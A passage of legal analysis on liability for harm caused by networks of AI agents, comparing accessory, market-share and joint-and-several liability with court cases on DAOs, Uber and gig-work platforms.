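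The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' infringement. Suppose a stall at Ana's market sold T-shirts with a copied drawing on them. After *Cox*, the artist would gain little by proving that the firm had been warned about Ana. The artist could still argue that the firm's own software did the copying, making the firm a direct infringer. Copyright law also still imposes vicarious liability on anyone who profits directly from an infringement and can supervise the infringer. An appeals court cleared Cox on that point because the company charged a flat monthly fee, and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling. A firm that took a percentage of the stalls' revenue would be at greater risk of liability. Since *Cox* concerns only copyright, state courts can keep a broader rule for ordinary torts.

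### English law on accessories

Under English law, knowingly helping someone commit a tort is not enough to make a person liable for it. In *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish Ltd* (2015), conservation activists had released a Maltese company's bluefin tuna from cages in the Mediterranean. The company sued the activists' British charity, which had raised £1,730 for the campaign through a mailing. The UK Supreme Court agreed that an accessory is liable only if they make a more than trivial contribution and share a common design to do the acts that make up the tort. The judges split three to two on the facts, and the majority upheld the trial judge's finding that the charity had contributed too little.

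The Supreme Court added a requirement of knowledge in *Lifestyle Equities CV v Ahmed* (2024). It held that people who procure another's tort or join in it are liable only if they know the essential facts that make it wrongful, even if the tort itself requires no knowledge. A company had sold clothes under a "Santa Monica Polo Club" label that infringed the "Beverly Hills Polo Club" trade marks. The company was liable whether or not it knew this, because a civil claim for trade mark infringement does not depend on fault. The claimants also sued its directors, a brother and sister, who were not liable because nobody had shown that they knew the essential facts.

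Under these rules, the visitor cannot sue anyone as an accessory. The harm came from putting a canopy over a running generator, and no human shared a design to do that. Any such design existed only in software. The owner of the handbag brand is better off, because Ana's business sold the bags and she is liable for that even if she didn't know they were fake. But the firm is liable only if somebody there knew, and if Ana had traded through a company, she too would have been liable only if she knew.

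### When nobody can say who did it

Accessory rules help a claimant who has found a wrongdoer and wants somebody else to pay as well. Different rules apply when a claimant cannot say which of several people caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions. A bird flew up, both men fired in his direction, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. Because both men had been careless, the Supreme Court of California required each to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole loss.

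This rule applies only if each defendant was negligent, and FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* adds that the claimant must show no third person could have caused the injury. The visitor knows what each worker did but doesn't know whether the firm's software or the second agent chose the generator's position. Suing the firm alone is like suing one hunter when the other has disappeared. The firm can blame an operator who is not in court, and the visitor cannot prove that this operator was careless, or even that only two agents were involved.

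The court in *Summers* relied on *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), whose facts are a little closer to the market. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the court required everybody who had taken charge of him while he was unconscious to explain their conduct. Ana's workers can easily explain theirs, because each has a message with exact instructions for where to put one object.

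The missing log may give the visitor a better argument. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), also from California, a father and son drowned in a motel pool and nobody saw it happen. The law required either a lifeguard or a sign warning that there was none, and the motel had neither. The court made the motel prove that its breach had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A lawyer could make the same argument against an operator that deletes its records the morning after an accident, but it works only if the operator had a duty to keep them. In *Sindell*, the court refused to apply *Haft* because the evidence had been lost through the passage of time rather than through any fault of the defendants.

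Sindell developed a malignant bladder tumour, which she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. The court thought it unfair to apply the *Summers* rule to the five companies in the appeal, because another company had quite likely made the pills.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, the Supreme Court of California ruled by four votes to three that if a claimant sues the makers of a substantial share of the market, each must pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by proving that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that claimants could now win large sums without proof that any defendant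 had probably caused their injuries. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the same court held that a maker with 10 per cent of the national market did not have a substantial share.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and their systems resemble one another. Lior concedes that courts have been reluctant to apply the rule to anything except DES. The rule was fair for DES because pills made to the same formula carried the same risk, so a company that sold a fifth of them probably caused about a fifth of the harm. But two agents built on the same model can send different instructions, so an operator's market share is no evidence of whether it sent the one that put the generator in the wrong place. Lior's argument is stronger for injuries that appear years after people used an AI system,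 which is closer to Sindell's situation.

### Who pays for the missing operator

Suppose the visitor overcomes all this and a jury finds everybody negligent, including the operator nobody can identify. It assigns 50 per cent of the fault to that operator, 20 per cent to the firm, 10 per cent to Ana and 10 per cent to each worker. The workers have no assets, but Ana can pay her share.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the firm pays $80,000 and Ana pays $40,000. The visitor collects $120,000 of the $400,000 and bears the other $280,000, including the missing operator's $200,000 share. Under joint and several liability, the visitor can collect all $400,000 from the firm, which gets back only Ana's $40,000 and bears the remaining $360,000, four and a half times its share.

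The result also depends on whether the jury may assign fault to somebody who is not in court. If it may not, it must divide all the fault among the other four. The firm's share then doubles to 40 per cent and Ana's to 20, and the visitor collects $240,000 even under several liability.

| Rule | Firm pays in the end | Ana pays in the end | Visitor collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, missing operator counted | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
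| Several liability, missing operator left out | $160,000 | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $360,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |

The objection to joint and several liability is that it makes people pay because they are solvent. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt at a Florida theme park when her fiancé rammed her car on a miniature motor-racing ride. The jury found him 85 per cent at fault, her 14 per cent and Disney 1 per cent. She could not sue him because they had since married, so Disney had to pay 86 per cent of the damages.

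Defenders of the rule reply that percentages of fault compare how badly people behaved, not how much of the injury each caused. If the poisoning would not have happened without the firm's negligence, that negligence caused the whole injury. Someone must also bear the missing operator's half, either the people who were negligent or the visitor, who did nothing wrong. The Supreme Court of California took this view in *Summers*, saying that wrongdoers should "work out between themselves any apportionment". The firm was also the only party that could have refused to let its agent deal with an agent whose operator it could not identify.

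That reply is convincing about the firm's behaviour, but the rule also applies to Ana. The visitor could demand all $400,000 from her, and as a sole trader she might lose her home despite bearing only a tenth of the fault. Lior would impose joint and several liability on everyone who counts as an AI agent's principal, and would choose principals by asking who was most able to monitor and direct the agent. At the market, the firm would probably meet that test before Ana did. But Lior relies on the American version of vicarious liability, which requires a court to treat software as a subordinate.

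States have settled the question differently. Massachusetts and Maryland keep joint and several liability, while Texas generally applies it only to a defendant who bears more than half of the responsibility, so the firm would owe $80,000 there. Under a 1986 ballot measure, defendants in California are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but owe only their own shares for pain and suffering. If the visitor had $250,000 in economic losses and $150,000 in damages for pain and suffering, the visitor would collect $295,000.

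England applies joint and several liability where several people cause a single injury that a court cannot divide, and European product law has a similar rule for firms liable for the same damage. In 2006 the House of Lords decided that employers who had each exposed a worker to asbestos should pay only in proportion to the risk they had created. Within three months, Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue.

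Arizona normally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, and juries can assign fault to people whom the claimant could never have sued. The state makes an exception for people who acted in concert, so proving concerted action can let a claimant collect more even from a defendant who is plainly at fault. But the exception covers only a conscious agreement to commit an intentional tort. Nobody meant to hurt the visitor, so the visitor would collect $120,000.

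## Court cases against decentralized autonomous organizations

Concerted action makes people liable for a wrong they agreed to commit. Partnership goes further, because partners owe the debts of their business even if they personally did nothing wrong. Since 2022, a regulator and several private claimants have used partnership and related rules in California against decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose token holders vote on how to run software and funds on a blockchain. Like Ana's network, a DAO may consist of strangers who deal with one another only through software and have never registered anything.

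### How a DAO works

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no bank has to keep the accounts. It can also hold programs called smart contracts, though these need not be legal contracts. The founders of a DAO typically publish some of these programs, issue tokens that carry votes, and give the token holders control over the code and the money.

Three people founded Lido in 2020. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Lido's business, taking the plaintiff's allegations as true. The Ethereum blockchain pays people to confirm transactions, but each must put up at least 32 units of its currency, worth over $99,000 in November 2024, and can lose them by cheating or making mistakes. Lido pools money from people who don't want to do this alone, and its token holders vote on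 who confirms the transactions. Contributors get 90 per cent of the rewards, those who confirm transactions get 5 per cent, and Lido keeps the other 5 per cent, about $50 million a year. Lido has more than 70 employees but no formal corporate structure.

Decisions usually start on a public forum. At Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, a token holder would propose an idea there and hold a non-binding "snapshot" vote. If the idea had enough support, token holders took a binding vote on the blockchain, through which they could change the code, pause trading or spend the treasury, where the DAO kept its fees.

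### Partners who never meant to be partners

In California, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Other American states have similar rules. Two friends who sell coffee from a van and split the profits are therefore partners. Each is jointly and severally liable for everything the partnership owes, including damages to a customer whom the other carelessly scalds.

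A company can be a partner too. New partners do not normally owe debts from before they joined. Whether a partnership exists is a question of fact, so a judge often cannot settle it at the start of a case.

A claimant can also treat a group as an unincorporated association, which need not be a business. In California, its members must have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, and they must use a common name in circumstances where fairness requires a court to recognise the group. The claimant can then sue the group under that name without listing its members.

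### Ooki DAO and the chat box

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a company, bZeroX, whose software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with partly borrowed money. In August 2021 the company handed the keys that controlled the software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The software went on taking bets and collecting fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, alleged that the founders had transferred control to make the business "enforcement-proof". In September 2022 it sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading platform and failing to check who its customers were.

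The CFTC could not find an address, an officer or anyone authorized to accept court papers for Ooki DAO, so it submitted the papers through the help chat box on Ooki's website, posted them on the forum, and asked the judge to approve this method of service. Four outside groups objected, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that a DAO is a technology and not an entity, so suing one is like trying to hold the internet liable. They also argued that the CFTC should have identified and served individual token holders.

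In *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the CFTC had properly served the DAO. He reasoned that the CFTC was suing the group that used the keys, which had passed from a company to the token holders. The token holders had joined by mutual consent, since anyone who did not want voting power could sell their tokens. He thought that holders who never voted also belonged to the DAO.

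California's rules for serving an association are written for associations that have an address. Because Ooki had none, Judge Orrick used a fallback rule that allows any method reasonably calculated to give actual notice. He relied on a 2002 decision that allowed service by email on a business that preferred to communicate by email. Token holders had also discussed the case on the forum and held a snapshot vote on how to respond, which showed that the papers had reached people. When the CFTC mentioned at a hearing that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, the judge ordered the agency to serve them too.

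Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO. The likely reason, according to Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto investment company Grayscale, is that anyone who did would identify themselves as a member and might then be personally liable (Blockworks, *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*).

In June 2023, Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California imposed a $643,542 penalty on Ooki DAO, or $214,514 for each of three violations (*Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). He also permanently banned it from breaking the same rules and ordered the removal of its website. The CFTC (2023) noted that the order extends to companies that host the site or register its domain name, which can be located.

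A default judgment is weak authority, because the judge accepts the claimant's factual allegations as true without hearing from the defendant. The outside groups contested the legal questions, so the rulings on those questions deserve more weight than the factual findings. But the judgment is against the DAO alone and does not order any token holder to pay.

Judge Orrick's approach to service might help the visitor at Ana's market, who cannot name the operator of the second AI agent. In England, Ms Cameron could not sue the hit-and-run driver because she had no way to deliver a claim to him. The second agent exchanged messages with Ana's, so it had an account of some kind. If that account still works, a court in California might let the visitor's lawyer send the papers there. The lawyer would have difficulty proving that a human would see them, and papers read only by software do not notify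 anyone. At Ooki, by contrast, token holders were arguing about the lawsuit within days.

The visitor could not sue the whole network as an association, because it never used a name. California courts have also refused to treat street gangs as unincorporated associations, since a gang's common purpose isn't lawful. In the counterfeit version of the market, a group that Ana had assembled specifically to sell fakes might therefore be harder to sue under California's definition than one that carelessly sold genuine goods. The federal definition does not require a lawful purpose, but it helps only claimants enforcing federal law.

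### bZx DAO and a careless mistake

A second case concerned the same DAO under its earlier name. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users who had lost cryptocurrency in a phishing attack sued for negligence. The defendants included investors who allegedly held the DAO's voting tokens. The users argued that the token holders were partners and therefore liable for whatever the DAO owed. A federal judge in San Diego refused to dismiss the claim. According to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*, this was apparently the first time a court had considered in substance what a DAO is under state law.

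This is the DAO case closest to the visitor's. The claimants were users harmed by someone's carelessness, and the partnership theory let them sue people who had not made the mistake themselves. The judge accepted, for the time being, a version of the theory under which anyone who held a token could be a partner.

Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that the judge twice cited Kistner's comments about using a DAO to avoid regulators. The judge added that courts will treat a business as a general partnership if its owners want the advantages of trading without the liabilities. Dechert also warns against reading much into the ruling, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the claimant's facts are true.

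### Lido and the investors who took part

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued Lido that December on behalf of himself and other buyers, arguing that it should have registered the tokens as securities. One founder lived in Cyprus, another in the Cocos Islands, and the third's location was apparently unknown, so Samuels also sued four investment firms as Lido's partners.

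Judge Chhabria allowed an alternative form of service in June 2024, and a *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* appeared on Lido's forum. This time a company called Dolphin CL, apparently created by token holders unaffiliated with Lido, came to court to prevent a default judgment. It argued that Lido was only software. The judge replied that software does not take votes, keep a treasury or hire staff. Dolphin answered that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity, an argument he found circular.

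The judge then had to consider who the partners might be. Samuels argued that they were only the holders with enough tokens to take a meaningful part in running the business, so the judge looked at what each firm had done.

Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and according to Lido was writing code and contributing to research. Andreessen Horowitz had paid $70 million for its tokens and announced that it would participate in governance. The question was closer for Dragonfly, which had bought $25 million of tokens, then used its votes to help approve a further sale to itself, and said it looked forward to being more active.

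Robot Ventures had joined in a purchase of 30 million tokens, and one of its founders had praised Lido, but Samuels could not point to anything the firm had done in governance. In November 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California kept the first three firms in the case. It dismissed Robot Ventures but allowed Samuels to add it again if evidence turned up.

The defendants objected that Lido did not look like a partnership. The judge said a partner needs only a right to share in control, so it did not matter that nobody controls Lido alone. Partners must normally consent to any new partner, whereas anyone can buy a Lido token. The judge said partners can change this rule by an unspoken agreement, and that founders who built a system open to all buyers had presumably made one. Samuels also did not need to allege an explicit agreement to share profits, because profit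 sharing is evidence of a partnership but not a requirement.

Some press reports made the ruling sound more final than it was. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* listed all four firms, including Robot Ventures, and reported that they "were found to have acted as general partners". The judge had decided only that three of them could be partners if Samuels's allegations were true. He added that the evidence might show a partnership of the founders alone, or one that included everyone who had ever voted. The next reported ruling, in September 2025, was on a side issue. According to Duane Morris (2025), the court held that the right to private arbitration had lapsed because nobody had asked for it until the case was many months old.

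### Compound and the fight over arbitration

Amanda Houghton and other investors brought a similar case over Compound, a lending service with its own DAO and token. Blockworks' *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed* reports that the token had fallen from more than $850 to about $38. The plaintiffs sued the two founders of Compound Labs and several investment firms, which together allegedly held a significant part of the voting power. In *Houghton v. Leshner* (2023), Judge Orrick also let the claim proceed at the pleading stage. The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had designed the system, persuaded exchanges to list the token and encouraged people to buy it.

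Andreessen Horowitz then asked the court to send the case to arbitration, relying on a clause in the user agreement of Coinbase, the exchange through which Houghton had bought her tokens. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC* (2025). The firm had waited twenty months, during which it filed motions and counterclaims and exchanged evidence. The clause also covered only disputes between Coinbase and its customer, so Andreessen Horowitz could not rely on it.

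This decision sets no precedent and does not address who Compound's partners are. In October 2025, almost three years after Houghton sued, the courts had decided only where the parties would argue that question. The Ooki ruling was a default judgment, and the courts that let *Sarcuni*, *Samuels* and *Houghton* proceed had assessed the plaintiffs' allegations, not evidence.

Claimants do worse when they sue the people behind a marketplace over what a stranger sold there. Some buyers lost money on fraudulent tokens bought through Uniswap, a decentralized exchange. They could not identify the issuers, so they sued Uniswap's developers and investors. A federal judge in New York dismissed their securities claims in 2023, comparing the case to suing the New York Stock Exchange over an issuer's fraud. The Block's *Uniswap wins full dismissal in long-running scam token class action* (2026) reports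 that she dismissed the remaining claims for good in March 2026, including one for aiding and abetting.

Lido, by contrast, had issued the tokens that Samuels bought. The firm that runs Ana's agent would want a judge to see it as similar to Uniswap. The visitor could answer, like the owner of the handbag brand, that the firm's software did far more of the work.

### Software that nobody controls

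The argument that a DAO is only software failed for Ooki and Lido, but a similar argument succeeded against the US Treasury. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix many people's cryptocurrency so that payments are hard to trace. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that the Treasury had exceeded its powers.

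The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreigners' property. In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers permanently gave up the ability to change or stop its central programs. The judges reasoned that those programs were not property because nobody can own something without being able to keep others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

*Van Loon* is a decision about one word in a sanctions statute, and it leaves open whether a victim could sue the people who wrote and released such a program. It is consistent with the California cases, since Ooki's token holders could pause trading and rewrite the code. Ana's market is like Ooki in this respect, because the firm can stop or change its agent at any time, and the sub-agents ran for only 36 hours. An AI agent released with no means of stopping it would be more like Tornado Cash, and a court would probably ask whether releasing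 it was careless.

### Registration, and whether partnership deters people

DAO members who don't want to be treated as partners can give the group a legal form. Wyoming has let DAOs form limited liability companies since 2021. Its Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, in force since July 2024, offers a form closer to the way DAOs already work. A group of at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose can choose to become a legal person that can own assets, sue and be sued. Members do not owe its debts just because they are members. The association may run a business and pay members reasonably for their work, but it cannot distribute profits to them.

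Critics of the California rulings think the decisions will discourage people from joining DAOs, or at least from running them well. DL News quotes the complaint that, after the Lido ruling, even posting in a forum could make someone liable. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, argued in her 2022 dissent from the Ooki action that if voting creates liability, careful people will stop voting. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, expects the risk of becoming a partner to discourage people from buying tokens.

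His remedy is to form a conventional legal entity. That is reasonable for Lido, which handles more than $30 billion of other people's money and can afford to set one up. Without partnership liability, users with no vote often bear the loss, as they would have in the phishing case. A partner who has to pay can also seek contributions from the others. The worry about forum posts goes further than the Lido ruling, since Robot Ventures took part in a 30-million-token purchase and was still dismissed from the case.

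The critics have a stronger case against *Sarcuni*, because its theory could make somebody with ten dollars' worth of tokens owe the same debt as a venture capital fund. Judge Chhabria's approach is fairer, but it rewards investors for staying passive. An investor who noticed weak security at bZx and campaigned to fix it would have looked more like a partner than one who never visited the forum. Criminal law similarly discourages an operator from reading its own alerts about counterfeit handbags.

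### Would anyone at the street market be a partner?

| | A DAO such as Lido | Ana's market |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Anyone who buys a token | People who each accepted one job, and the operators whose software took part |
| Who decides | Token holders, by vote | The AI agents, within Ana's request |
| Money | A shared treasury | Ana's own money, which the agent spends |
| Where to find it | A public website and forum | Nowhere, once the agents finish |
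| How long it lasts | Years | 36 hours |
| Profit | Lido may one day pay its token holders | Ana keeps whatever is left |

Partners still owe a partnership's debts after it dissolves, so nobody could escape liability just because the market closed. But a one-night project looks more like a joint venture than a partnership, and a joint venture requires its members to share profits. The main obstacle to finding a partnership is that partners carry on a business as co-owners, and this business belongs to Ana.

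The two workers are not her partners, for the same reasons they were not in a joint enterprise. The court dismissed even Robot Ventures from the case, though it owned some of Lido's tokens, because it had too little say in Lido's decisions.

The firm is a better candidate because its software made most of the decisions, which looks like management. If the firm also takes a percentage of the stalls' takings, the visitor could argue that this is profit sharing, but that argument mostly fails under California's partnership statute. Sharing gross takings does not by itself make people partners, and even a share of net profit raises no presumption of partnership if it is payment for services. The visitor would have a serious case only if the firm shared in the profit as an owner and could overrule Ana about how to run the market.

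It is even possible that the second agent's operator was Ana's business partner. Suppose the two agents agreed that Ana and this operator would split the profits, and that neither agent could change the layout without the other's approval. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two people's software can form a contract even if neither person knows about it. People can also become partners without intending to. Ana might therefore have entered a partnership without reading any of the messages. A judge could well refuse to go that far, on the ground that people cannot run a business together if neither knows the other exists. But the investors in Lido did not think they were partners either, and three of them failed to get the claim dismissed.

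Such a partnership would be bad for Ana and of little use to the visitor. A partnership is liable for a partner's carelessness in the ordinary course of its business. If the visitor could prove that the missing operator had been careless, Ana would owe all $400,000 even if she had taken every reasonable precaution. But the partnership would not make the operator easier to find or increase Ana's assets. Partnership by conduct helps a victim most when one of the partners is rich and has a known address, like Andreessen Horowitz. At the market, only the firm might fit that description, and it is probably not a partner.

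## Court cases against gig-work platforms and online marketplaces

The online platform that supplied both workers may also be worth suing over the poisoning, along with the firm that runs Ana's AI agent. The platform presumably has an office, a bank account and a record of each job. Gig-work platforms, such as Uber for car rides and Deliveroo for meals, match customers with people who do single jobs for them. They usually argue that they only introduce strangers to each other. Drivers, injured passengers and shoppers have all challenged that defence in court, and it has generally been least successful when the company had the most control.

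### Uber's drivers in the UK Supreme Court

Uber had about 40,000 drivers in the UK in 2016, when an employment tribunal heard a test case brought by two of them, Mr Aslam and Mr Farrar. They claimed the minimum wage and paid leave. British law gives these rights to "workers", a category that covers employees and those self-employed people who personally do work for someone who is not their client or customer.

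Under Uber's standard contracts, each ride was a deal between the driver and the passenger. One Uber company supplied the app, collected the fare and kept 20 per cent as a service fee. Another, Uber London, was supposedly just the driver's booking agent. Uber also stressed that drivers could work whenever and as much as they liked.

Uber drivers won at every level, ending with the UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021). The judges found no factual basis for calling Uber London the drivers' agent. Uber London had no written contract with the drivers, so the judges inferred the relationship from how the parties behaved. They concluded that Uber London sold rides to passengers and engaged drivers to carry them out. They also thought it wrong to start from the paperwork, because the law protects people who have little say over their pay and conditions, and companies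 in a strong bargaining position could otherwise use paperwork to remove that protection.

The court based its decision on five facts about the work. Uber set the fare, and drivers could not charge more. Uber imposed the contract terms. It monitored how many requests drivers turned down or cancelled, and logged them off the app for ten minutes if they did so too often. Passengers rated drivers from one to five, and a driver whose average stayed too low received warnings and eventually lost the work. Uber also limited contact between drivers and passengers to what the trip required, so drivers could not build up customers of their own. In practice, drivers could earn more only by working longer hours.

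The app enforced some of this by logging drivers off automatically, and the judges still treated it as control by Uber. It would therefore be hard for an operator to argue that, because its software wrote the instructions, nobody controlled the worker. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes similar decisions elsewhere. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

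*Aslam* was about who owes drivers their pay and holidays. It does not establish that Uber must pay for a driver's careless accident, because vicarious liability depends on employment or something close to it. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), Lady Hale declined to make the statutory category of worker the test for vicarious liability. The finding in *Aslam* that Uber London itself sold the ride does help passengers, because a company that sells a service is normally in breach of contract if the person it sends is careless. It would not help the visitor to Ana's market, who had bought nothing from the platform or the firm.

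### Dynamex and Proposition 22 in California

California went further than the UK by putting the burden of proof on the company. *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* (2018) concerned a delivery business that had turned its drivers from employees into contractors. The Supreme Court of California held that, under the state's wage rules, a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it does not control how the worker does the job, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business of the same kind. The legislature extended this test to most of the state's employment law, starting in 2020.

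The usual-business requirement was the hardest for Uber to meet, as the company said its business was technology, not transport. A federal judge had already rejected that description in 2015, comparing Uber to a taxi company that calls itself a technology company because it dispatches cabs by radio. In October 2020 a state appeals court upheld an order requiring Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as contractors.

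Less than two weeks later, voters approved Proposition 22, a ballot measure on which Uber, Lyft and other companies had spent about $200 million. It makes app-based drivers contractors if the company lets them choose their hours, decline jobs and work for rivals. In return, drivers get some benefits, including guaranteed minimum earnings for the time they spend on jobs. The Supreme Court of California upheld the measure in 2024.

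Proposition 22 covers only rides and deliveries, so the people who placed the generator and hung the canopy would still come under the *Dynamex* test. If Ana regularly puts on markets, setting one up is part of her usual business, and a Californian court could well find that she employed them both for the evening, even though she never learned their names. The platform would argue that its business is finding workers, and the firm would argue that its business is software. The *Dynamex* test suits a short-lived network better than *Aslam* does because it does not depend on how long the job lasts. In *Aslam*, the British judges relied heavily on drivers' dependence on Uber, and workers would not become dependent on Ana in 36 hours.

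### The EU's presumption of employment

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), also puts the burden of proof on the company, but only after the worker shows facts that indicate direction and control. The law then presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. What counts as direction and control depends on each country's own law and practice. The presumption does not extend to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country chooses to apply it there, and for older contracts it covers only the period from 2 December 2026.

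Some of the rules also protect people who really are self-employed. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can demand an explanation of any decision that software made or supported. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations.

The directive's rules on intermediaries are the most relevant to networks of agents, because platforms sometimes deal with workers through a chain of subcontractors. The European Union acknowledges in the preamble that such chains blur responsibility. Governments must give these workers the same protection as people who contract with the platform directly, and where appropriate must make the companies jointly and severally liable. When a court finds an employment relationship, national law must make clear who owes the employer's duties. These rules protect workers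 and give no claim to a passer-by injured by the work.

It is unclear whether the firm that runs Ana's agent would count as a platform under the directive. The firm meets three of the definition's four parts, because it provides a service at a distance, does so at a customer's request, and uses automated systems to recruit people and price their work. A single request is enough, so a one-night job counts. But organising paid work must also be a necessary and essential part of the service, which is probably not true of a general-purpose agent that sometimes hires somebody. It might be true of an agent designed to run events with hired labour. The directive excludes websites that merely advertise jobs or list available people, so a bare noticeboard for agents would be excluded too.

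Few workers can use the presumption yet. On 1 December 2026, the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Lithuania was the fourth to meet the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) gives the same count and reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

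The other 23 countries are at different stages. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A directive binds governments, and an individual generally cannot enforce it against a private company until it becomes national law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. The Commission can take late countries to court, but so far it has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)).

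### Passengers who sued Uber

Passengers have sued Uber over dangers they faced while using the app, including attacks by people who did not drive for it. In 2017 and early 2018, three women ordered Uber rides home from nightspots in Los Angeles. Before their drivers arrived, men with Uber decals on their cars abducted and raped them. Anyone could print the decals from Uber's website. The women alleged that Uber kept advertising itself as a safe way home after police had told it about such attacks.

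In *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that Uber owed no duty to the women who were attacked, even if their allegations were true. A transport company owes special care to passengers in its charge, but these women were still waiting for their rides, and Uber controlled neither their movements nor their surroundings. The court agreed that the attacks were foreseeable but held that this was not enough, because such crimes were not a "necessary component" of Uber's business.

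Two years later, in *Jane Doe v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), three Ninth Circuit judges considered another impostor's attack under Californian law and declined to follow that decision. Their ruling sets no precedent, and one of them dissented in part. The majority predicted that the Supreme Court of California would ask whether Uber's entire conduct had created a risk. They relied partly on a case in which a police officer told a driver to stop in the central strip of a freeway, where another vehicle hit the car. The officer owed the people in the car reasonable care, even though someone else's bad driving caused the crash.

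On the passenger's evidence, Uber had put strangers together in cars where one controlled the other's freedom, encouraged vulnerable people to use the service, and let drivers keep their decals after it dismissed them. It also knew more than its riders about the dangers and was better able to guard against them. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case in which a man advertised a party on social media and unknown people attacked some of the guests. He had merely invited people and owed the guests no duty.

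The freeway case is promising for the visitor. The firm's software may have told one worker where to put a generator and another where to hang a canopy, directing people into danger much as the officer did. This claim would rest on the firm's own conduct, so the visitor would not have to show that a worker was careless. The platform only supplied the workers, so it looks more like the host of the party. The visitor would still have to prove which software chose the positions. California's courts can also refuse on policy grounds to recognise a duty, as the state's Supreme Court did in a 2023 case about COVID-19 that the federal judges had relied on for their test.

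### What juries and an arbitrator decided about real drivers

Juries have since heard claims about assaults by Uber's actual drivers. In September 2025, a state jury in San Francisco considered a woman's claim over a 2016 attack. It found that Uber had been negligent about safety, but that this negligence was not a substantial factor in causing her harm, so she received no damages.

In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix reached almost the opposite result in a passenger's lawsuit over her rape by an Uber driver in Arizona in 2023. The jury rejected her claims that Uber was negligent and that its app was defectively designed, but awarded her $8.5 million because the driver was Uber's apparent agent. Under apparent agency, a company is liable for someone who reasonably appeared to the victim to act on its behalf, whatever its contract with that person says. The jury refused to award punitive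 damages, and Uber said it would appeal.

The Phoenix case was the first of several test trials that help both sides value thousands of similar federal claims. Law360's *In Uber Assault Trial, A Courtroom Tests Truth Face-To-Face* describes another, in Charlotte, North Carolina. Claimants won both federal trials held so far, according to *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) from Consumer Notice, a website that also seeks new claimants. Uber settled the third case, brought by a Texas woman, just before opening statements (Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*).

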